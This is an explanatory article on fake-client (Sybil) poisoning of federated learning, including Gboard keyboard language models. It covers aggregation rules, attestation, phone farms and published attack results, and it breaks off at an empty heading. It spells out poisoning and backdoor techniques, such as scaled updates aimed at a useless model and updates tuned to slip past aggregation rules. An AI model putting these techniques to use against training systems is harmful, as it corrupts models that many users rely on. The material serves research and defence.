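# Fake clients in federated learning: Sybil attacks, device attestation and secure aggregation

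## How federated learning works and how it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The standard example is a phone keyboard, whose model has to learn from what people really type to suggest the next word well. People type passwords, addresses and private messages, so the text stays on their phones. Each phone trains the model on its own text and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server then combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They called the participating devices "clients" and the change that each client sends an "update".

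The server never receives the text, which protects the typist but also means the server cannot check whether an update came from real typing. Someone who can enrol a thousand phones could therefore influence what the keyboard model learns. How much influence they would have is largely a matter of arithmetic, starting with a single round of training.

### One round of training

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described how Google ran these rounds on Android phones. A phone checks in with the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, so that training neither slows it down nor drains its battery. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during one time window. The server randomly selects a few hundred and tells the rest to come back later. It sends each selected phone the current model and a program for training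 it.

The phone runs that program over its stored examples, usually using stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters in small steps in the direction that reduces the model's errors. The phone then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the difference, called its update, to the server. The server waits until enough updates have arrived, ignores any that come late, and adds the average update to the model. If too few phones report in time, the server abandons the round.

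McMahan and colleagues weight the average by how much data each client holds. Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples on that client, and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round. The new model is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 1.0, and five phones with the same number of training examples send updates of +0.1, +0.2, +0.2, +0.3 and +0.2. The average is +0.2, so the parameter moves to 1.2. If the fifth phone instead belongs to an attacker who ignores the training program and sends −10, the average becomes −1.84 and the parameter drops to −0.84. The attacker could also outweigh four thousand honest phones by sending a number a thousand times larger.

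Real training uses larger rounds than this, and many more of them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained this way over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and 8.5 million of them contributed. If selection had been uniform, an attacker's thousand phones would have contributed one update every five or six rounds on average.

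An attacker's phones make up a larger share of the devices training a model when the language has fewer users. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, estimated that the populations behind the models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices. In the smallest population, the same thousand phones would supply about eight of the 6,500 updates in each round. That figure assumes uniform selection, but Daly and colleagues note that phones available more often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be selected, which would favour an attacker who kept a rack of phones permanently on charge.

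### Phones and organisations

All of this concerns cross-device training, in which the clients are phones or other consumer devices. In cross-silo training, the other main setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks that want a common model but cannot pool their records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts cross-silo training at 2 to 100 clients and cross-device training at up to ten billion, of which 50 to 5,000 typically take part in a round. Cross-silo clients normally all take part in every round.

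A hospital that takes part in federated learning is known by name, bound by a contract and present in every round, so the other participants can hold it to account. A phone in cross-device training has no identifier that the server can look up and may appear only once. The server also expects 5% or more of the phones in a round to drop out before finishing, so it has little chance to build up a record of which ones misbehave. A single malicious client could do enormous harm among ten banks but may do hardly any among millions of phones, at least if the server limits the effect of each update. Fake clients are still mostly a cross-device problem, because an attacker can't invent thousands of banks without being noticed.

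### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting the training so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) sorts the attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of input. The paper considers this a serious threat to deployed systems because a modest loss of accuracy is hard to notice. An operator whose model reaches 80% cannot tell that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

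A targeted attack makes the model err on particular inputs without affecting its behavior on others. In a backdoor attack, the errors appear on any input with a feature the attacker has chosen. The feature can occur naturally, as in Avent and colleagues' example of an image classifier that labels every green car a bird. It can also be an artificial mark that the attacker adds to an image to trigger the error. A backdoor in a keyboard might make it suggest a company's name whenever somebody types a certain phrase. Avent and colleagues treat targeted and backdoor attacks as one class, and the boundary between them is not sharp. Both are hard to detect because the model's overall accuracy may not change.

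Attacks also differ in what the attacker tampers with. In data poisoning, the client's software runs as intended on corrupted data. The simplest version is label flipping, which pairs each training example with a wrong answer. An attacker could also poison a keyboard's training data by typing the same sentence over and over. In model poisoning, the attacker skips the training and sends an update he constructed himself, as the fifth phone did above.

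Data poisoning always results in an altered update, so a model poisoner can imitate anything a data poisoner does, but a data poisoner can't produce every update a model poisoner can. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with either input, is always 0 or 1. Bad data can therefore produce only those two values, while a model poisoner can submit a value of a million. To do this, the attacker must control the software on the device or operate without a genuine device.

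### Aggregation rules

The aggregation rule is the formula the server uses to combine the updates. The −10 defeated one such rule, the plain average. Researchers have proposed many replacements, and the table applies the four that matter here to the five phones, with the attacker sending −10. In the table, $m$ is the number of malicious clients the server guards against, $K$ is the number of clients in the round, and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the length (norm) of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

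| Rule | What the server does | Resulting step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all updates | −1.84 |
| Norm bounding | Multiplies any update longer than a limit $\tau$ by $\tau/\lVert\Delta\rVert$, then averages | +0.06 with $\tau = 0.5$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value, separately for each parameter | +0.20 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values for each parameter, averages the rest | +0.17 with $m = 1$ |
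| Multi-Krum | Repeatedly picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours, then averages the $c$ picks, where $K - c > 2m + 2$ | Five clients are too few |

Multi-Krum's condition is stricter than it looks. With 50 clients and $m = 5$, the server can keep at most 37 updates.

This toy case, in which the median beats norm bounding, makes the median look better than it is. Real people type different things, so honest updates differ, and a rule that discards unusual values also discards some honest ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients. The plain average, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Plain Krum, which keeps only one update, reached 46.9%. Multi-Krum also needs a lot of computation, which grows with the square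 of the number of clients.

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum require the server to choose $m$ without knowing how many clients are malicious. The median doesn't require this guess, but it still relies on most clients being honest. An attacker who can create fake clients at will can push the number of malicious clients past whatever the server assumed, so all three rules depend on some other mechanism to limit that number.

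### Differential privacy, attestation and secure aggregation

Even an averaged model can retain something that only one person typed. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one client's data can change the result. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two populations that differ by one user. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

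$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody who studies the finished model can tell with any confidence whether a given user took part. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports more than thirty Gboard language models with $\delta = 10^{-10}$ and $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ ranges from about 2.7 to about 880,000, so the formal guarantee is much stronger for some models than for others.

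To provide differential privacy, the system clips every update to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum. Clipping is the same as norm bounding, so Avent and colleagues also discuss differential privacy as a defence against poisoning. But the limit applies to each client, so an attacker with a thousand clients can shift the sum up to a thousand times as far as an attacker with one.

The version that Xu and colleagues published for Gboard has a second gap. The phone clips its own update, and a timer on the phone keeps it from taking part too often. A client that isn't running the genuine software can ignore both limits unless the server has its own check.

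Attestation is a signed statement about which device and software are making a request. Trust in that statement rests on the hardware or the platform's maker. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update.

### Where the method is in use

Google's keyboard, Gboard, has the longest public record of using federated learning. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) dates Gboard's first model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, a next-word predictor for Spanish, to February 2022. In June 2023 Google launched a model for US English that combined such a guarantee with secure aggregation. By then, Gboard's requests to the server carried an attestation token to protect against botnets, which are networks of devices that one operator controls remotely. Daly, Eichner and colleagues report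 that by 2024 Google had also applied federated learning to text selection on Android and suggested replies in its Messages app. Apple and Meta had their own production systems by then.

Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* presents a newer design that computes statistics inside trusted execution environments. These are hardware-isolated areas of a machine, designed so that outsiders can verify the code they run and the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter it. According to InfoQ (2025), Gboard uses the system to find new words in more than 900 languages. Google has since moved model training into such environments as well.

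In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, Gboard phones no longer compute updates for these models. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Only programs that Google has listed in a public log can obtain the key. They run inside trusted execution environments on the server, where all the rounds of training now take place. For the Japanese model, the server collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. An English model took three weeks to train, while its predecessor took two months. Daly and colleagues also mention Apple's use of federated learning for Siri and its QuickType keyboard, along with cross-silo projects that train on hospital records and on banks' payment data to detect fraud.

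Daly and colleagues present the new design as a gain in privacy and efficiency, but it also limits what a malicious client can do. The phone sends no update, so an attacker cannot fabricate one, and he cannot skip the clipping because it happens on the server. He can only attack Gboard models trained this way by poisoning the data. Systems in which phones still compute their own updates remain open to both data poisoning and fabricated updates, and the attack research by Shejwalkar and colleagues assumes this older design.

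The new design does not by itself limit how many clients one person can enrol, and it may make each fake client more likely to contribute to the model. Three in four of the available phones never contributed to the Japanese model under the old system, whereas a fake client in the new system is certain to be included if its upload is accepted before training starts.

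## Fake clients, compromised phones and phone farms

An attacker who wants a thousand clients can take over a thousand strangers' phones or create fake ones. Security researchers call these fake clients Sybils, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Both the problem and the best-known result about it predate federated learning.

### One party under many names

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) studies peer-to-peer systems, where strangers' computers store files and run calculations for one another. The usual protection against a dishonest computer is to give the same job to several computers, but that fails if they are really one computer under several names. Douceur therefore distinguishes an entity, the party that actually exists, from an identity, the name by which others on the network know it. In a Sybil attack, one entity forges multiple identities.

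He showed that one entity can always pass for several unless a central authority vouches that different identities belong to different entities. The only exceptions require conditions that he considered unrealistic in any large system. Without such an authority, a computer can either test newcomers itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

Two identities can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one machine could not do alone. Douceur considered three such tests. The newcomers could have to answer within a short time, to store a large block of unique data, or to solve a puzzle. In the puzzle, the tester picks a random number $y$ and each newcomer must find $x$ and $z$ such that

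$$\text{the last } n \text{ bits of } \mathrm{hash}(x \mid y \mid z) \text{ are all zero}$$

A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that trial and error is the best available way to find an input whose hash starts with a required number of zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the newcomer's work, but the tester can still check the answer in one step.

All three tests have to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that machine's resources can pass as $\rho$ identities. If the tester doesn't challenge everyone at the same time, the attacker isn't even limited to $\rho$, because he can pass under one name, free his machine and pass again under the next. Storage is a partial exception because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, but this ties up most of every honest participant's storage for as long as testing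 continues.

Vouching has the same weakness. If $q$ accepted identities must vouch for each newcomer, then $q$ colluding entities can vouch for an unlimited number of fake identities. So can a single attacker with the resources of $q + 1$ of the weakest machines. If the honest machines run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of $q$ machines. With 1,000 honest machines and $q = 10$, the attacker gets 100 identities.

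These tests are poorly suited to phones in federated learning. Some phones are far more powerful than others, an attacker may own a server, and phones check in over days or weeks, whenever they are charging. Training takes a lot of computation, but it can't serve as the puzzle because the central server can't tell whether an update came from training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, consider a system inherently susceptible to Sybils if participants can join and leave freely.

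Federated learning has a central server, which Douceur's peer-to-peer systems lacked, but having a server is not enough to establish clients' identities. The server receives messages over a network, as the computers in those systems did, and it needs some evidence that two messages come from different parties.

### What makes identities scarce

Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, sorted the defences into trusted certification, resource tests and social networks. The social-network methods look for clusters of accounts with few links to anyone else. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh point out that these methods are of little use in federated learning because the server has no record of who knows whom. That leaves resource tests and several kinds of certification.

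The most direct defense against fake clients is a trusted issuer that checks each participant's legal identity. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes this check for hospitals, which are few and already known by name. A keyboard app that required a passport would lose most of its users, and the provider would hold a record of users' identities despite having promised to protect their privacy.

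A phone number is easier to ask for. Online platforms commonly text a code to confirm that a person is opening the account. According to the University of Cambridge, there is now a global market for getting round this check, in which companies run farms of thousands of SIM cards to receive the codes. Requiring a phone number therefore makes each identity more expensive to create but doesn't tie it to a person.

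With certified hardware, the manufacturer places a secret key in each device, which the device uses to prove who made it. An attacker then needs one device per identity, but can still buy more devices. Douceur knew of such a scheme and classed it as reliance on a trusted authority, the company behind the keys. He also warned that systems with an implicit authority can lose it through an unrelated change. His example was a file-storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a proposed privacy feature would have made much easier to vary.

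Proof of personhood is meant to give every living person exactly one token, ideally without recording who they are. One version has people gather in many places at the same time. This comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions for a resource test, because each person has only one body and everyone is tested at once. Another version scans people's irises to check that the same eye has not registered before. Both are burdensome for people who only want a keyboard app. They also exclude people who can't attend a gathering or get access to a scanner, and anyone with a token can still rent it out.

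### Accounts, devices, apps and clients

These methods count different things, any of which a provider may call a user. An account is a record on the provider's servers. A device is a piece of hardware, and an installed app is one copy of a program on a device. An enrolled training client is an installed app that meets the conditions for training and whose update or data the server accepts, and only these clients influence the model.

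The number of accounts and the number of clients can be very different. A person with a phone and a tablet may honestly have one account and two clients. A spammer may run ten thousand Facebook accounts by script through the website and have no clients, because none of those accounts has a copy of an app that trains. Deleting the accounts would then not protect the model. Even if the spammer did have clients, deleting the accounts might not remove them, since a phone can take part in cross-device training without giving the server an account name.

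Stolen and shared passwords also distort the count. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* (Levine, Shields and Margolin) treats impersonation and shared accounts as separate attacks on identity. An impersonator uses an identity that belongs to someone else, while friends who share a password make several people look like one.

Research on poisoning does not always distinguish fake accounts from fake clients. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) say that fake clients are easy to introduce when a model is trained on Facebook or Twitter users, because those networks have so many fake accounts. This is true only if an account is enough to enrol a client. Shejwalkar and colleagues also refer to "millions of fake accounts" when they advise providers to fix attestation first, although the harm to the model would come from millions of fake clients.

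### Five hard cases

A participant's identity, device, software or data can be fake, and the well-known attacks differ in which of these they fake.

| Case | Identity | Device | Software | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator running fifty copies of an app | False | False | Genuine or altered | False |
| Rack of phones bought by one person | False | Genuine | Genuine or altered | False |
| Stranger's phone with malware | Genuine | Genuine | Usually altered | Genuine or false |
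| Genuine user who types nonsense | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine | False |
| Provider's employee who changes the app | Genuine | Genuine | Official but malicious | Genuine |

An emulator is a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. Mozaffari and colleagues note that one machine can run many emulated phones, all under the attacker's full control. *XFED* (2026) describes emulators and virtual machines as a fairly cheap way to multiply clients, though a less promising one where the system verifies who is taking part. Attackers can also rent virtual devices instead of running their own. In July 2026 PPC Land reported on cloud-phone services, which let customers remotely control rented virtual Android devices. Everything about these clients can be fake except the app, which may be an unmodified copy.

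A phone farm uses real hardware. The *Satori Threat Intelligence Report* from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, defines it as dozens, hundreds or thousands of mobile devices that one operator runs as a single fleet. IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans* describes one that belonged to Doublespeed, a firm that promotes its clients' products through AI-generated social media accounts. A hacker said he could reach about 1,100 of its phones, and he used one phone's camera to take a picture that appeared to show it on a rack with others. If someone enrolled those phones in federated training, a hardware check would find 1,100 genuine devices, but they would not represent 1,100 separate users.

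Shejwalkar and colleagues define "compromised clients" as any that an adversary owns or controls, including phones that an attacker buys and roots, which removes the operating system's restrictions. Here, these phones count as fake because no genuine user was ever behind them. The label affects which defences look relevant. Anti-malware software may protect a stranger's phone, but the owner of a phone farm will not install it.

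A stranger's phone infected with malware is clearly a compromised client. The owner and the text on the phone are real, and the attacker may be able to read the text as well as alter it. A device is harder to classify if its owner never used the training app. Mozaffari and colleagues consider an attacker who buys access to hijacked traffic cameras, installs the training app on those that lack it and fills them with synthetic data. The resulting clients are fake even though the cameras are genuine and belong to someone else.

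A real user who types nonsense passes every identity check, including proof of personhood. The server receives much the same data whether he is poisoning it on purpose or a toddler has got hold of his phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues make this point about untargeted attacks in general, which a detection system can't distinguish from random faults. A thousand real people who agree to type the same slogan are not Sybils either, so limiting each person to one client does not reduce their influence. Only a limit on what each client can contribute does.

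An employee of the provider can do more than any of these attackers. If an employee adds malicious code to an official release, genuine phones receive it signed by the company. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an insider at the app could more plausibly compromise a double-digit percentage of clients than an outside botnet could. They add that such a person could probably control the server too, in which case they could also create fake clients there. Most poisoning research assumes an honest server and so doesn't consider this kind of attacker.

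### From fake to compromised

Mozaffari and colleagues found that research on poisoning had split into two groups. One assumes that the attacker compromises fewer than 1% of the real clients. The other assumes that the attacker injects enough fake clients to exceed 10%. Mozaffari and colleagues place attacks on a spectrum according to how many real clients the attacker has compromised, from all-fake attacks to all-compromised attacks, with hybrids in between.

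The two ends also differ in how they change the population. Compromising a client turns an honest one malicious, while a fake client is an addition. With $N$ genuine clients at the start, an attacker who wants a malicious share $s$ must compromise $sN$ of them or add

$$F = \frac{s}{1-s}\,N$$

fake ones. For a tenth of a system with 1,000 genuine clients, that means 100 takeovers or about 111 inventions. For half, it means 500 takeovers or 1,000 inventions.

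Fake clients are usually still far cheaper than compromised ones, because the attacker doesn't have to install malware or get past the security on someone else's device. Even if he runs them on hijacked devices, he needs fewer devices. In the traffic-camera example, Mozaffari and colleagues assume that 1% of the cameras run the target app and that the seller doesn't know which. The attacker must therefore buy access to about 10,000 cameras to compromise 100 clients with real data, but he can run 100 fake clients on any 100 cameras.

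What he gives up is knowledge of the real data. A fake client receives the current model whenever the server selects it, but it holds nothing that a genuine user produced. The simplest attack works without such data. The attacker takes a useless model with random parameters $\theta'$, and each fake client sends

$$\lambda(\theta' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current model and $\lambda$ is a large number. If a parameter stands at 1.2, the useless model has −0.8 and $\lambda$ is 10, every fake client sends −20. This drags the model towards uselessness if the server takes a plain average, but a value of −20 is easy to spot among honest updates near 0.2.

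An attacker with real data can be more subtle. He trains on the compromised phones as their owners' apps would have done and averages the results to get an estimate $\bar\Delta$ of what honest clients are sending. He then submits

$$\bar\Delta + \gamma\omega$$

where $\omega$ is a harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the largest step that the server's aggregation rule will still let through. Without $\bar\Delta$ he has to guess what an acceptable update looks like.

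More fake clients don't solve this problem. Fung and colleagues observe that extra Sybils give the attacker more influence but no more information, since all of them see the same model. When the clients are phones, however, the server sends each round's model only to the phones it selects, so an attacker with more fake clients sees the model in more rounds but still learns nothing about what people type.

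In a hybrid attack, the attacker compromises a few clients and uses their data to train a generative model, which produces new examples similar to its training data. The attacker then gives these synthetic examples to many fake clients. In experiments by Mozaffari and colleagues, this often did nearly as much damage as an attack in which every malicious client was a compromised real one. They note that the attacker doesn't need to compromise any clients if good public data exists. For a keyboard in a widely spoken language, public text may be a reasonable substitute, though people write differently to their families than they do on the web.

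The spectrum is useful for comparing attacks, but its placement of real products rests on an assumption. Mozaffari and colleagues put Gboard and Siri at the compromised end and state that attackers cannot inject large numbers of fake clients there, citing Shejwalkar and colleagues for a thorough discussion. But Shejwalkar and colleagues "assume" that production systems have adequate protection against Sybils, and support this with a short argument about the cost of botnets. They did not test any product's defences. Fung and colleagues assume the opposite, that account and device checks are absent or that the attacker can bypass them. Much of the disagreement over how dangerous Sybils are comes from these different assumptions, which experiments on aggregation rules cannot test.

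### What Sybils are for

A Sybil attack does not harm a model by itself. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) treats it as a way to amplify poisoning, and Fung and colleagues list other uses.

| Target | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Untargeted or targeted poisoning | The model errs in general or on chosen inputs |
| Other clients' privacy | Data inversion or membership inference | The attacker reconstructs someone's data or learns whether a record was used |
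| Fair exchange | Free riding | The attacker gets the model without contributing anything useful |
| Resources | Inflation of training time, bandwidth or computation | The server and honest clients waste effort |

They also classify how the Sybils behave. Clones train on identical data, act-alikes train on different data, and "clowns" send updates that an algorithm made up. The Sybils may act without coordination, synchronise occasionally as a swarm, or do so every round as puppets. Some stay in the system and can build up a good reputation, while others leave and rejoin so that the server cannot link them to their past behaviour. Leaving and rejoining matters less on phones, where the server usually has no lasting identifier for each client anyway.

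The attack on training time, which Fung and colleagues named training inflation, was new. A server can fix the number of training rounds in advance, or it can save effort by stopping once the updates become small or the error on a set of test examples stops falling. Sybils can prevent either of these signs by continually pushing the model away from the point where it would settle. This is a denial-of-service attack, since it uses up the computing time of the server and every honest client.

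Fung and colleagues demonstrated the attack with ten honest clients training a simple classifier of handwritten digits and five Sybils sending poisoned updates, which kept training going indefinitely. Because an operator would probably notice that, they also had the Sybils ease off after a while, either by sending almost nothing or by gradually reducing the size of their steps. This let the attacker choose when the model settled. Multi-Krum did not help when the server had set it to guard against only two malicious clients, but it stopped the attack when the setting exceeded the number of Sybils.

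Five Sybils among fifteen clients make up a third of the total, a far larger share than anyone has shown to be feasible against a large keyboard model. A server that stops after a fixed number of rounds cannot be delayed this way, although the Sybils can still spoil the final model.

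## How much damage a given share of malicious clients does

The harm that malicious clients do depends on how many of them the server selects in each round and on what its aggregation rule does with their updates. The number selected is a matter of sampling. As before, a malicious share $p$ takes $pN/(1-p)$ fake clients beside $N$ genuine ones. If the server picks $n$ clients at random, the chance that it picks at least one malicious client is

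$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies both formulas to two of Google's keyboard populations. The smaller has 0.8 million devices, the lowest estimate Xu and colleagues gave for any Gboard model. The larger is the 35.5 million phones available for training the Japanese model.

| Malicious share | Fakes needed beside 0.8 million | Fakes needed beside 35.5 million | Rounds of 50 with a malicious client | Rounds of 5,000 with a malicious client |
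|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80 | 3,550 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 801 | 35,536 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 8,081 | 358,586 | 39% | Almost all |
| 10% | 88,889 | 3,944,444 | 99.5% | Almost all |

Shejwalkar et al. and Mozaffari et al. ran their experiments with 25 to 50 clients a round, while production rounds can have 5,000. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, an experiment with 50 clients a round selects one every 200 rounds on average. A production system with 5,000 would select at least one in two rounds out of five. This difference matters a great deal when the server takes a plain average of the updates, but hardly matters when it uses a rule that limits each update.

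### Unlimited and limited updates

If the server takes a plain average of the clients' updates, a single malicious client can outweigh all the honest ones, so the last two columns of the table show roughly the chance that a given round destroys the model.

Norm bounding changes the calculation. If $m$ of the $n$ updates in a round are malicious and none can be longer than $\tau$, their combined contribution to the average satisfies

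$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i \right\rVert \le \frac{m}{n}\,\tau$$

On average $m/n$ equals $p$ whatever the size of the round, so the attacker can push the model by about $p\tau$ per round. Over 3,000 rounds, as many as the Japanese model took, this adds up to $0.3\tau$ for a share of 0.01%, less than a third of the length allowed to a single update, and $300\tau$ for a share of 10%. These totals assume that all the attacker's updates point the same way, and they leave out the honest clients' updates, which pull the model back.

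However, honest clients' updates shrink as training goes on. Mozaffari and colleagues measured the length of the updates in a run with $\tau = 0.5$ and 10% fake clients. As the model converged, the honest updates shrank below the limit, while the fake ones stayed at 0.5. If the honest updates shrink to 0.04, the honest 90% of clients contribute at most 0.036 to the average, even if their updates all point the same way, while the fake 10% contribute 0.05. If only 0.1% of clients were fake, they would contribute just 0.0005.

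The trimmed mean has a different weakness, which is that it discards honest values along with malicious ones. With the five phones, discarding the attacker's −10 also meant discarding the highest honest value, so the model moved by 0.17 instead of the honest average of 0.20. With a hundred fakes among a thousand honest clients, the rule removes a hundred honest values from the opposite end. If the fakes always pull in the same direction, this small bias recurs in every round.

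Median aggregation is robust as long as most clients in the round are honest, but the malicious share varies by chance from round to round. If 30% of all clients are malicious and each round samples 25 at random, the attacker has a majority in about one round in sixty.

### Targeted attacks on rare inputs

In a targeted attack, only the honest clients whose data bears on the target counteract the attacker, not all of them as assumed so far. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave each of ten honest clients the images of one digit and trained a simple classifier for 3,000 rounds, combining the clients' updates with a plain average. They then repeated the training with one or two Sybils, which held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

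| | No Sybils | One Sybil | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s classified correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| 1s read as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Other digits classified correctly | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

The two Sybils were a sixth of all clients but two-thirds of those with images of 1s. Only one honest client had such images, so the other nine could not correct the error. Neither Sybil needed to send an unusually large update, so a limit on update size might not have stopped them.

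Giving each client only one digit is an extreme arrangement, and in most systems many honest clients would have images of 1s. In a keyboard's training data, however, most phrases are rare. If one user in 10,000 types a certain phrase, only 80 people in a population of 800,000 have any data on it, and 80 fake clients would match them in number. This comparison is rough, because a language model also learns from similar phrases that other people type. Still, it suggests that a share of fakes too small to affect overall accuracy could change the keyboard's predictions for a few chosen phrases.

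Fung and colleagues also note that a Sybil can increase its weight in the average by copying its data, since the usual formula gives more weight to clients with more examples. The limit of $(m/n)\tau$ therefore holds only if the server weights all clients equally or caps the weights. They used the experiment to motivate a filter for suspiciously similar updates.

### Attacks with a tenth of the clients

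Lowering a model's accuracy on all inputs takes more clients. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) introduced the attack described earlier, in which fake clients pull the model towards a useless model with random parameters. Cao and Gong tested it with 1,000 genuine clients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) and Purchase, in which the model sorts shoppers into 100 groups using 600 yes-or-no facts about what they bought.

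Cao and Gong express the number of fake clients as a percentage of the genuine clients. Their 10% therefore means 100 fake clients for 1,000 genuine ones, so 9.1% of all clients are malicious. Their 25% means that 20% of all clients are malicious.

Ten fakes reduced models trained with plain averaging to random guessing on all three tasks. Against the trimmed mean, 100 fakes lowered the Purchase model's accuracy by 32 percentage points, and 250 lowered it by 49. This test favoured the defence, because the server was given the exact number of fakes and trimmed that many values from each end.

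Cao and Gong also tried two cruder attacks, in which the fake clients sent random noise or tried to reverse the model's latest change. With 100 fake clients, these attacks lowered the Purchase model's accuracy by at most 4 points. Cao and Gong suspect that these attacks push the model in different directions from round to round and partly cancel out, whereas an attack with a fixed target pushes the same way every round. This explanation fits the bias that remains after trimming.

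The server selected every client in every round by default, but the attack worked about as well when the server selected only 1% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues had attributed the safety of production systems largely to the small number of clients in each round. Small rounds don't help here because they contain fewer honest clients as well as fewer fakes, and the trimmed mean depends on the ratio between them.

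Norm bounding reduced the damage but did not prevent all of it. On Fashion-MNIST, Cao and Gong limited the length of the updates before applying the trimmed mean. Accuracy was 85% with no attack and no limit, and only 68% under attack with the best limit they found. A tighter limit weakened the fake updates further, but it also shortened the honest updates and made the model worse even without an attack.

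Mozaffari and colleagues compared fake and compromised clients at equal shares. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 1,000 clients, selected 25 of them in each of 2,000 rounds and combined their updates using the median. Without an attack, the model reached 76.05% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing.

| Attacker's clients | Accuracy at 10% share | Assumed price | Accuracy at 20% share | Assumed price |
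|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fake | 49.04% | $112 | 32.78% | $251 |
| One compromised, the rest fake | 33.53% | $111 | 13.29% | $250 |
| Five compromised, the rest fake | 33.48% | $500 | 11.49% | $500 |
| All compromised | 33.10% | $10,000 | 10.61% | $20,000 |

The prices are based on the traffic-camera example and assume that access to each hijacked device costs a dollar. They are useful for comparing the attacks, but much less so for estimating the cost of an attack on a real product. The dollar figure also holds only if nothing stops the device from enrolling.

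The attacker needed very little real data. The single compromised client held one picture of an airplane and none from three of the ten classes. But the attacker did need the generative model. When Mozaffari and colleagues instead copied the pictures from five compromised clients to the fake clients, the loss at a 10% share was 11 points instead of 43.

They also tested other aggregation rules and repeated the experiments on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 people. The next table gives the loss in percentage points when 10% of clients are malicious.

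| Rule | CIFAR-10, fake | CIFAR-10, compromised | FEMNIST, fake | FEMNIST, compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.0 | 43.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 55.8 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| Norm bounding, $\tau = 0.5$ | 26.3 | 37.1 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Norm bounding, $\tau = 2$ | 58.0 | 73.7 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 49.3 | 0.3 | 5.7 |

Multi-Krum almost entirely removed the fake clients that had no information about the real data, whose updates look unlike those of honest clients. Against compromised clients on CIFAR-10, it did no better than the median. A tight limit on update length protected the model better than a loose one, but it reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy without an attack from 83.7% to 78.9%.

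The task mattered at least as much as the rule. The same attacks at the same share often did around ten times as much damage on CIFAR-10 as on FEMNIST, which Shejwalkar and colleagues describe as an easy task. A defence can therefore look strong because its designers tested it on an easy task. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the works they reviewed used only MNIST, which they consider inherently robust, and that 40% used simplistic attacks. None of the experiments described so far used a keyboard model, and it is hard to guess whether one would behave more like FEMNIST or CIFAR-10.

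### Shares below one per cent

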